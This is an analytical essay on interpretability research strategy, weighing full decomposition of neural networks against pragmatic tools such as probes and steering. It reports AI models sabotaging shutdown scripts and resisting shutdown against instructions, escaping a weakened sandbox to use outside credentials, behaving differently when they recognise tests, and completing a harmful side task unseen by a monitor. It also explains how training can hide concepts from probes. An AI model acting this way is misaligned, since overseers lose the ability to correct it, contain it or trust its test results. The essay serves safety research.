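Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind use this case as their main example of useful work that did not require deep understanding. They write that measured misalignment fell to 0 percent because the tests had begun to measure evaluation awareness instead, and that steering revealed a rate of about 8 percent. Both figures match Anthropic's, but they apply only to the 100 invented scenarios, and 8 percent was the highest rate for any steering direction tried. Most directions produced rates between 0 and 5 percent.

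Choosing the highest of many results tends to overstate an effect. Even if this had been the only result, eight cases in 100 would be compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 15 percent. The 8 percent figure might also be too low, since the steering may have suppressed recognition only partly.

The summary also attributes too much of the improvement to recognition. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on these scenarios, no matter how the researchers steered it. On the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40 percent of the time, while the steered Sonnet 4.5 did so at most a few percent of the time. Anthropic concludes that recognition explains some of the improvement but not all of it.

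Nanda and colleagues write that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass the test. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool anyone. Its researchers suspect recognizing a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

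A more basic doubt is that a single direction may combine several concepts. Suppose a direction v is the sum of two others, e for recognizing a test and g for behaving ethically. Steering the model away from v weakens both, so the model might misbehave because g is weaker, even if recognizing tests had never affected its behavior.

As a control, the researchers steered the model along ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones, and it never misbehaved. This makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. The chosen directions could still contain ethical content, however. Anthropic cannot rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because the pairs of prompts do not mention good or bad behavior. Nanda and colleagues also doubt it, though they call it an important possibility to check. The wording of the prompts is only partly reassuring, because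 a model may have learned to associate tests with good conduct so closely that any direction for one includes some of the other.

Researchers could study this using models whose behavior outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently during evaluations. If suppressing such a model's recognition that it is being tested brought back the planted behavior and no other misconduct, the method would be easier to trust on a model like Sonnet 4.5.

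The audit shows that the perfect score was less reassuring than it looked. Similarly, Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception in Apollo's tests.

The model's written remarks raised the suspicion, the SAE showed that related features had grown during training, and steering tested whether they mattered. Nanda and colleagues stress that, despite years of work on SAEs, the best steering direction came from a single pair of prompts. This is true of the main result as they report it, but in the longer conversations the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content was one of the two directions with the broadest effects.

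### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown script

Researchers can sometimes explain alarming behavior without looking at activations. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* that some models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 initial experiments.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a follow-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to run a command repeatedly to receive math problems, then submit all its answers. The third time it ran the command, a message warned that running it again would shut the model down, so obeying meant leaving the task unfinished.

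The researchers read what the model wrote right after the warning. Even when they had told it in advance to allow the shutdown, it sometimes looked for a way to finish the problems or save its progress. They guessed that it did not know which instruction took priority, so they changed the prompt to test this and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
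| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The first figure, 93 percent, may overstate how often the model sabotaged the script, because the researchers counted any other action as a failure too, including a harmless look at the files. o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini also complied every time under the last three versions. Nanda and colleagues had considered more elaborate internal methods, which would have taken substantial resources to use on Gemini, but they did not pursue them once the simple approach worked.

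Unclear instructions convincingly explain what Gemini did in this setting, but they may not explain every model's behavior. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some of the models interfered with the shutdown up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. When the Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's clearer prompts, those prompts also worked less well than the team's own. The team concludes that behavior in this setting is too sensitive to wording to be much evidence for or against a mild preference for self-preservation.

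A commenter on the Google DeepMind post questions whether the explanation is as harmless as it sounds. The commenter argues that a model that resists shutdown to finish its math problems has worked out that staying on helps it reach a goal, and that the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Clear instructions may override this reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replies that the results fit a narrow version of the idea, in which the model protects only its assigned task, and provide no extra evidence for a general drive to survive. The researcher seems right about the evidence, but the commenter is worried about what more capable models will do with the same reasoning, which the experiment could not test.

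The investigation also depended on Gemini writing down what influenced it. Its reasoning often mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle, including in 89 percent of the failures that followed an instruction to allow shutdown. Gemini's behavior would have been harder to explain if it had suspected this without writing it down. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. If that trend continues, methods that read activations will matter more, whether or not they lead to a full decomposition.

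### Internal methods in later audits

Anthropic continued to use SAEs and steering after Sonnet 4.5. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes isolated cases in which the model left out concerning information. Anthropic followed up by monitoring SAE features for signs of deception. The system card also says that the model internally conflated roleplay with deception. An active deception feature might therefore mean only that the model is playing a character.

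Anthropic monitored the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, on a large scale during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, lists SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The researchers found the features that mattered by using gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would affect the output.

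*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer tool that describes activations in sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together, rewarding them when the reconstruction is close to the original.

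The verbalizer has an advantage over an SAE because nobody has to work out what thousands of features mean. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable. They could contain a plausible mistake, or a code that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they used other methods to check the cases they present.

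The team used the tool in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The auditors of Sonnet 4.5 had worried about this possibility. On a separate benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the tool did better than those using the baseline methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is a meaningful improvement on the early auditing games, where training documents often revealed the answer.

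Better detection has not stopped models from recognizing tests. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on behavior had been modest so far.

By November, the newest models were expressing this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. The article also describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from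 outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The improvement could be real, or the newest model could be recognizing the test more often, or both. Repeating the test with recognition suppressed, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5, would help tell these explanations apart.

Model behavior has continued to influence Anthropic's overall assessment of risk. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had increased uncertainty. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

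In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The models' behavior drew attention to these cases, though internal methods may help explain them afterwards.

### Representations that a model could put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an explanation for why some of a model's internal states are much easier to read than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that language models keep a small set of representations that they can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The idea comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialized processes share information through a common workspace.

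To find these representations, the researchers measure what a layer's activations tend to make the model say. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the table of numbers that records how each output of a calculation responds to a small change in each input. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations h would affect the model's final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts:

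J = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub>/∂h

They then multiply an activation by J and use the model's output step to turn the result into a ranked list of words. The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. If a small change makes the word "fake" more likely in one prompt and equally less likely in another, the effects cancel. A word ranks highly only if the activation would generally make the model more likely to say it.

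The words the lens shows often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". In alignment tests it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out hidden malicious behavior. These findings agree with the 2025 steering results, but they don't fully resolve the doubt about what the directions contain, because a representation of "fake" could also carry information about how to behave.

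Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that tended to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. A person who saw these words would at least know what to investigate next.

Researchers outside Anthropic can try the method on models they have access to. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. To reproduce the audit results, outside researchers would need access to the activations of Anthropic's own models.

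The finding fits integration in the weak sense. Many parts of the network seem to read from and write to the workspace, so they interact a great deal. Yet the workspace's contents are often recognizable words, and the researchers can remove one and observe what changes.

The workspace is only part of the model. When researchers suppress its contents, the model can still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it struggles with more complicated reasoning. Unless researchers extend it, the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or piece of a word). Its output in roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as giving an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace, so finding no bad intentions with it cannot show that a model has none.

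### How the payoffs depend on integration

Nanda and colleagues think networks contain some legible structure, which reveals the main factors behind their behavior, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also matter for performance. On this view, interpretability has succeeded where it concentrated on the legible structure and has made little progress on the rest.

This interpretation does not imply integration in the strong sense, because the prominent parts have recognizable roles. The tail may be messy in itself or only look that way with present tools. Nanda and colleagues note that larger SAEs capture some concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, so at least part of what looks like a tail can be interpreted. They add that their change of direction does not depend on this interpretation.

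The table compares what researchers could expect if full decomposition is attainable, if Nanda and colleagues are right, and if networks are strongly integrated.

| Safety goal | Full decomposition attainable | Legible structure plus messy heuristics | Strong integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitoring | Works, and researchers can learn when a monitor will fail | Works for prominent properties | Written reasoning may still help; probes are unreliable on new kinds of input |
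| Correcting evaluations | Researchers can suppress recognition of tests and check for side effects | Possible, with uncertain side effects | Requires more realistic tests |
| Finding a hidden goal | Likely, with a good search | Likely if the goal is prominent | Depends on behavior and training data |
| Ruling out a hidden goal | Possible in principle | A clean audit lowers the probability | Internal methods add little |
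| Predicting behavior in new situations | Detailed predictions, if the situation is known | Broad tendencies, with surprises | Only by testing similar situations |

**Low-compute monitoring** depends least on which view is right. A company can run a probe on every conversation with little extra compute, and the near-perfect results for harmful intent show that probes can work without a decomposition. Monitoring a model's written reasoning does not require the model to have separable parts. In one test for the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic told the model to complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without alerting a monitor. The model always revealed the side task in its reasoning when the monitor could read it. When the model could reason in private, it completed both tasks undetected 43 percent of the time. A full decomposition would mainly help by revealing what a monitor had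 missed and which unfamiliar inputs would cause it to fail.

**Correcting evaluations** means finding out how a model would behave if it did not recognize the test. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is what one would expect if networks have some legible structure. Steering worked well enough to expose a problem, but nobody could say exactly what else it had changed. With a full decomposition, researchers could check whether a direction for recognizing tests also carried ethical content, and remove one without the other. In a strongly integrated network, suppressing recognition might change the model differently in every scenario, so the corrected rate would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it does not recognize a test.

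More realistic tests would help in all three cases, though they are getting harder to write. Nanda and colleagues note that models can detect text written by other language models, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce tests. Anthropic also cautions that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough, because evaluators need to see it act normally in realistic, high-stakes situations.

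Investigators need only one good lead to find a hidden goal, not an explanation of the whole model. If the word "secretly" appears in the Jacobian lens's output, for example, they can follow it up with behavioral tests. A goal that influences many of a model's decisions is probably in the part of the model that interpretability tools can read. A goal that matters only in rare circumstances might not be, and a model could also pursue something harmful through many small habits that no single feature represents. Most of the evidence so far comes from goals that researchers planted, which may be easier to read than goals that arise by accident.

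**Ruling out a hidden goal** is harder because it requires coverage of the whole network. Suppose that the probability of a hidden goal before an audit is p, and that the audit would detect such a goal with probability d. If the audit finds nothing, and innocent models always pass, the remaining probability is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden goal, and an audit would detect such a goal 50 percent of the time, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 5 percent. With a 90 percent detection rate, it falls to about 1 percent. Nobody knows the detection rate for a naturally occurring goal in a frontier model. Tests with planted goals provide an estimate, but it may be too high. Running several audits helps less if they all miss the same part of the network.

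In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed during training. They say this does not rule out deception. The sparse autoencoder covered only one layer, and its features did not capture everything in it.

The *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly uses several kinds of evidence to argue that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment assessments. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. Its argument is about probability and does not require an inventory of everything the network contains. A better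 decomposition could still help, because it would raise d.

Predicting a network's behavior in new situations is difficult even with complete knowledge of the network. A modern AI agent reads websites, uses tools and acts on the results, so its behavior depends partly on what those websites will contain, which can't be learned from its weights. It also chooses some of its words at random. Nanda and colleagues count this among the reasons that full reverse-engineering seems out of reach.

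A partial understanding can still support predictions about tendencies. The Google DeepMind team predicted that Gemini would allow shutdown if instructed to prioritize it, and it did in all 1,000 runs. But the team does not expect its instructions to work in every version of the environment. If a long tail of heuristics also influences a model, some new situation will probably activate one that nobody has studied. In a strongly integrated network, researchers could still observe regularities in behavior, but they would have little basis for judging where else those regularities would hold.

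### A scan or a complete inventory

These differences help explain a disagreement about the long-term goal of interpretability. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a hope that researchers might one day list all of a model's features and search the list to gain confidence that the model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Ruling out behavior in this way requires something close to full decomposition.

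Even a complete list of a model's features might not be enough to detect deception. A feature for deception could be harmless, since a model needs to represent deception to understand a novel. Deception could also result from an unusual combination of individually harmless features. Researchers would therefore have to understand how the features interact as well as what each one represents.

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. A doctor can find a tumor on a scan without understanding everything in the patient's body. Amodei hoped for a very accurate scan, but his comparison suggests that partial methods could approach this goal gradually, by detecting more kinds of problems more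 reliably.

Nanda and colleagues doubt that near-complete reverse-engineering is achievable, and think it unnecessary for making AI safe. They cite self-repair and the persistent reconstruction error of SAEs, and they see no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to use at the frontier. They no longer think internal methods are inherently more rigorous than behavioral ones, since both can mislead. But they do not rule out that ambitious work could succeed with more time and investment.

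The audits so far support these doubts about present methods more than they support Olah's hope, but they also show progress toward Amodei's scan. In less than a year, Anthropic went from testing a short list of suspected directions in Sonnet 4.5 to tools that can suggest, in words, things a model has detected that don't appear in its output. How often these tools miss problems is still unknown. Medical scans are useful partly because doctors can compare the results with surgery and with what later happens to patients. Researchers don't yet have an equivalent way to learn when a scan has missed a hidden goal in a frontier model.

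## How much the verdict should change the division of research effort

Someone can believe that full decomposition will probably fail and still want some researchers to attempt it. Philosophers of science, following Larry Laudan, distinguish accepting a theory from pursuing it. A researcher needs good evidence to accept that a network can be fully decomposed, but can pursue the idea just by thinking that the attempt is worth the effort. That judgment depends on the odds of success, the payoff, the alternatives and the time available. Conversely, a researcher who expects decomposition to succeed eventually might work on something else because success would come too late.

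### What repeated failures do to the odds

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates for real networks. Let p be the probability, before anyone tries, that full decomposition is attainable. Let q be the chance that a generation of tools fails even though it is attainable. If it is unattainable, every generation fails. After n failures, the probability that full decomposition is attainable is:

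pq<sup>n</sup> / (pq<sup>n</sup> + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.5 and q is 0.8. After four failures, the probability that the goal is attainable falls from 0.50 to 0.29. The next generation has only a one-in-five chance of success if the goal is attainable, so its overall chance is 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.058.

Now suppose a rival project costs the same and succeeds half the time. To break even, a successful decomposition must be worth 0.5/0.058, or 8.6 times as much as a success for the rival. Before any failures it had to be worth five times as much. If each generation had a better chance of success, the same four failures would matter far more:

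| Failures so far | Attainable, if q = 0.8 | Value needed to break even | Attainable, if q = 0.5 | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 times the rival | 50% | 2 times the rival |
| 1 | 44% | 5.6 times | 33% | 3 times |
| 4 | 29% | 8.6 times | 6% | 17 times |

Failed attempts to decompose neural networks count heavily against decomposition only if each attempt had a good chance of success. Some early attempts did not. Single neurons were poor candidates for the parts of a network, and a training flaw made early sparse autoencoders (SAEs) underestimate the strength of every feature. Researchers could roughly estimate that chance by testing each tool on networks whose parts they already know.

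The formula also assumes that the attempts fail independently. If all four tools failed because of one flawed assumption, their failures count as one, and the probability falls only to 44 percent. A fifth tool that relied on the same assumption would fail too. SAEs and transcoders, for instance, both rely on the assumption that only a few directions are active at a time. Someone who blames that assumption for their shortcomings should be more hopeful about full decomposition, but should fund methods that don't rely on the assumption.

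Unlike the tools in the example, real tools can be useful without fully succeeding. SAEs fell well short of full decomposition, but they helped auditors find signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized when it was being tested. Because of benefits like this, complete success would not need to be as valuable to justify the research.

### What a deadline changes

Safety research is most useful before developers build the systems it is meant to make safe. In the invented example, the chance that at least one of the next k generations succeeds is the current probability that decomposition is attainable, multiplied by 1 − q<sup>k</sup>. Suppose four generations have failed, q is 0.8 and each new generation takes two years. The chance of success is then about 6 percent if the deadline is two years away, 14 percent if it is six years away and 20 percent if it is ten. Even with no deadline, the chance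 could not exceed 29 percent, which is the current probability that decomposition is attainable.

Nobody knows the real deadline. If two years and ten years were equally likely, the chance would be about 13 percent. Someone can therefore think the work worth some investment without being confident that the deadline is far off, though the chance that it is near counts against the work.

### Why everyone should not make the same bet

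A field can divide its effort between the two projects in the example. Philip Kitcher and other philosophers have studied how a scientific community should divide its labor, and the best division may include a project that nobody considers the most promising.

In another invented case, a field has 100 researchers, and success with either of two methods would solve its problem. If all 100 work on the simpler method, it has a 60 percent chance of success. With 80 it has a 58 percent chance, because the last 20 people add little. Those 20 could give the ambitious method a 10 percent chance. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.42 × 0.90), or about 62 percent, so the field does slightly better by splitting up.

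The gain is small, and different numbers would reverse it. But where the next researcher would help most depends on how many people already work on each method, as well as on which method is more promising overall. Someone pessimistic about decomposition could still want more people to work on it if hardly anyone did.

### The case for scaling down

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and planning as if it will not succeed, though they don't ask researchers to abandon it. They base this on conceptual arguments and on the field's track record, which they think should influence funding more than the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

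Hendrycks and Hiscott begin their review of interpretability research with feature visualization, a 2015 technique that shows what activates a neuron in an image model. The neurons often responded to several unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They end with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

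This list is discouraging, but it isn't a series of independent failures at full decomposition. Saliency maps divide up the input rather than the network. Feature visualization usually treated single neurons as the parts, which most researchers no longer do. The list better supports a narrower complaint, that interpretability researchers have often become excited about a method before testing it properly.

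Their advice about strategy is easier to accept. Nobody has fully decomposed any language model, so a company shouldn't rely on doing so to make its next model safe. That is a reason to have other safeguards, but it doesn't settle how many researchers should keep working on full decomposition.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed for complete reverse-engineering. It gave SAEs lower priority in March 2025, and in December it announced a broader move toward what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda traces the change to the team's work on SAEs in 2024. The team spent months trying to make SAEs reconstruct a model's activations more accurately with few active features. The numbers improved, but Nanda doesn't think he learned much in the first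 half of that year. The team didn't know how much error was acceptable, or what reducing it would make possible.

The team learned more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests. It now recommends choosing a goal that matters for future systems, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests, and then a proxy task that stands in for that goal and can be measured on today's models. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing complicated ones only where those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team suggests limiting this to about two weeks and then looking for a task that confirms they have found something.

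Google DeepMind gives several reasons for the change:

- Today's models display behavior that safety researchers could once only imagine, such as recognizing tests and exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. Researchers can therefore try out methods on problems closer to the ones they eventually want to solve.
- Ambitious work has made less progress than the team hoped, and most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools.
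- The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It gives enough weight to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, within two to five years to favor research that would be useful by then.
- Curiosity-driven research appeals to many researchers, so the team expects the field to do too much of it. It thinks the next researcher to choose a project would probably have more impact with a pragmatic one.

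The argument about timing doesn't depend entirely on AGI arriving soon. Nanda and colleagues say they would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because they think long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that researchers can check. They call ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several." They also accept that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration and that some of the field should pursue it, though they disagree among themselves about how much.

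Because the decision does not depend on the team's view of what networks are like inside, new evidence that they are less integrated than they look would not be enough to return the team to full decomposition. This is reasonable in the invented example. Raising the chance that full decomposition is attainable from 29 to 50 percent would only lower the value it needs to break even from 8.6 times the rival's to 5 times. A better tool, a longer deadline or a more valuable result could change the decision just as much.

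Nanda had been moving in this direction for some time. In a July 2025 interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes and said that safety would need a portfolio of methods. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarized his new view of interpretability as a "high chance of medium big deal" instead of a "low chance of incredibly big deal." A 5 percent chance of something worth 100, for example, has the same expected value as a 50 percent chance of something worth 10, so the choice between them depends on probabilities and payoffs that nobody can estimate well.

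### Gao's case for continuing

Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* a few days later, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He compares full understanding to a debugger and argues that it would carry over to future systems better than the alternatives. He reasons that AGI will probably differ greatly from current models, and that a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. He compares using such methods to fixing a program by changing likely-looking settings until it runs again. He thinks many pragmatic methods are certain to break eventually, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

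An experiment on Claude Mythos Preview shows how a partial understanding can mislead people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of interpretability, Anthropic found SAE features for security risks and unsafe code that were active when the model took overly aggressive actions. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been helping it detect that an action was risky and hold back. People who knew only when the features were active might have expected suppression to make the model safer. The experiment revealed this mistake before anyone relied on it, which supports testing interventions directly, but an understanding of how the features influenced the model's decisions would have allowed someone to predict the result.

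Simple methods may also become less effective as models improve. One way to get a model to reveal a secret is to write the first few words of its answer and let it continue. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post expects this to work less well on models smart enough to detect it, and suggests testing methods on models that researchers have taught about it. Nanda prefers problems that arise naturally in real models, such as Sonnet 4.5 recognizing when it is being tested, because they are more realistic.

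A commenter on Gao's post argues that simple methods can only help so much. Many of them produce a signal of bad behavior that developers can use to improve the model. But the more developers optimize against the signal, the more they encourage the model to hide the behavior instead of stopping it. Astral Codex Ten explains how this could happen with a probe. Suppose a developer penalizes a model during training whenever its activations point in the direction for a certain concept. If the concept helps the model earn rewards, training can move it to another direction that the probe doesn't read. The commenter thinks a deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause of a problem, and might be harder to evade. Nobody has shown this for a large model.

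Nanda and colleagues are less sure that ambitious work will carry over. They expect the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current language models, and find it hard to predict what would transfer to systems that didn't. Gao's argument is strongest for general principles about how networks work. A complete list of one network's parts describes only that network, so it will help with later ones only if similar parts recur. Gao hopes they will, and proposes first building a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, then using the patterns in it to make the next one easier. Methods that are too demanding for frontier models could then contribute to less demanding ones later.

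He also rejects the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback, since researchers can measure progress by moving to stricter tests. He sees the obstacle as social, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one. Researchers therefore have little incentive to write it up unless the field learns to reward rigor.

Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible but defends pursuing it as a big bet that could bring large benefits. OpenAI similarly calls its work on sparse models "a very ambitious bet" in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, and expects a long path to understanding its most powerful models. Gao and Nanda therefore disagree more about how valuable success would be, and how soon simpler methods will fail, than about whether decomposition will succeed.

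### Curiosity and the telescope

Another defense of long-term work is based on curiosity rather than safety. At a workshop in December 2025, David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, was asked for his opinion of Nanda's post. His reply, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), tells a story about Venetian glass. In 1600 the craftsmen of Murano were making useful lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope that magnified about 20 times, and showed the Venetian Senate distant ships hours before anyone could see them with the naked eye. Then he pointed it at the sky, with no practical purpose, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity to study what thinking is, because it is a second example of intelligence that researchers can take apart.

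A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long been interested in whether the Earth moves and hoped the telescope would help answer that question. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story is less of a challenge to Google DeepMind's advice, since Galileo had an important question and an instrument that could quickly provide evidence about it. The story is also a famous success, and such stories are a poor guide to how often curiosity leads to useful results.

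A commenter on Google DeepMind's post broadens Bau's point, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking them to plan for results within ten years might have kept them from developing those theories. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both could be right, because a few breakthroughs can matter more than many small improvements. Bau himself considers it most important to use interpretability to expand what people know, for instance by teaching them things that AI systems have learned and no person has known before, a priority that doesn't reduce to either usefulness or curiosity.

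### Whether task scores select against understanding

Google DeepMind recommends judging even ambitious reverse-engineering by what it achieves on tasks, not by how accurately it reconstructs a network, and expects this to be more controversial than its other recommendations. Critics worry that it would gradually eliminate research aimed at understanding. A team that studies a model's internals has extra work to do before it can attempt a task, but its score is compared with those of prompting and other methods that skip this work. If only the score counts, the field will drop projects that discover something true about a network but score lower than a prompt, and keep projects that score higher for reasons nobody understands.

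Natural language autoencoders helped AI agents audit a misaligned model, but their developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description. Researchers who looked only at task scores might count these autoencoders as progress in understanding models, when they are a useful tool that nobody understands either.

Nanda and colleagues answer that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher can use an explanation to predict how a small change to a prompt will alter a model's behavior, then check the prediction. The circuit that OpenAI's researchers found for closing brackets did well by this standard because it predicted two surprising mistakes. The objection therefore applies mainly to tasks where only performance matters, such as detecting or steering toward a concept.

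But other parts of their advice make ambitious work harder to justify. They hold research on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because the quirks of these models may not carry over to frontier ones, and rigorous decomposition currently works only on small models. The two-week limit could also be too short for some projects. Jack Lindsey, who led the internal audit of Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful for confirming a discovery but not very helpful while he is looking for one. One team he supervised began by asking what a model's assistant persona is, and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. It eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the persona, which suggested concrete tests, such as whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. Nanda and colleagues think Lindsey's team can work this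 way because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgment, advantages they expect most researchers to lack.

Task scores can also stop measuring what researchers care about. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pivot, calls this the pivot's main risk, because the more people optimize a proxy task, the further it may drift from the real goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss every carefully planned deception. They recommend checking regularly for such gaps. Reconstruction error has the same weakness, as the team's experience in 2024 showed, so it is sensible to use several measures. A project that explains more of a network under strict tests should get some credit even if it beats no baseline yet, but a long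 series of such projects with no practical result should count against the approach.

### How many people work on each approach

Whether the next researcher should leave decomposition depends partly on how many people already work on it, and the available figures are rough. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on dividing models into parts and explaining what the parts compute. Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 for work that applies simple tools, such as probes and steering, directly to safety problems.

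If these figures are right, about three times as many people work on reverse-engineering as on pragmatic interpretability. Moving 20 of them to pragmatic work would reduce the reverse-engineering staff by 10 to 20 percent and increase the pragmatic staff by a third to two-thirds. That is a good argument for moving some people but a much weaker one for moving most of them.

The figures are not very reliable, though. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the source of these estimates, says that its authors are not specialists in most of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry. The categories also overlap. Lee Sharkey is listed under both, and the reverse-engineering entry includes a project on automated auditing agents that would fit at least as well under the pragmatic one. Many of the people counted in the reverse-engineering entry study particular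 mechanisms and are not trying to decompose a whole network.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives a lower figure of fewer than 150 people working on interpretability full time worldwide, which was its author's best guess in 2025. He concluded that the field needs radically more investment. Goodfire would benefit from that investment, but the field's small size could still be a good reason to expand both approaches before moving people away from either. Nanda and colleagues themselves find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Their impression is that most of the field does curiosity-driven science, a broader category.

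There seem to be no comparable estimates from after the pivot, so it is unclear how many people followed Google DeepMind's advice. Neither Nanda nor Gao appears to have publicly reversed his position in 2026. Ambitious work continued, including a decomposition of a small language model's weights and the Alignment Research Center's study of tiny networks. According to Astral Codex Ten, interpretability is starting to feel exciting again after the disappointments of 2024 and 2025, but researchers no longer hope that one technique will do everything. Much of the excitement is about tools that describe a model's activations in words and don't require a full decomposition.

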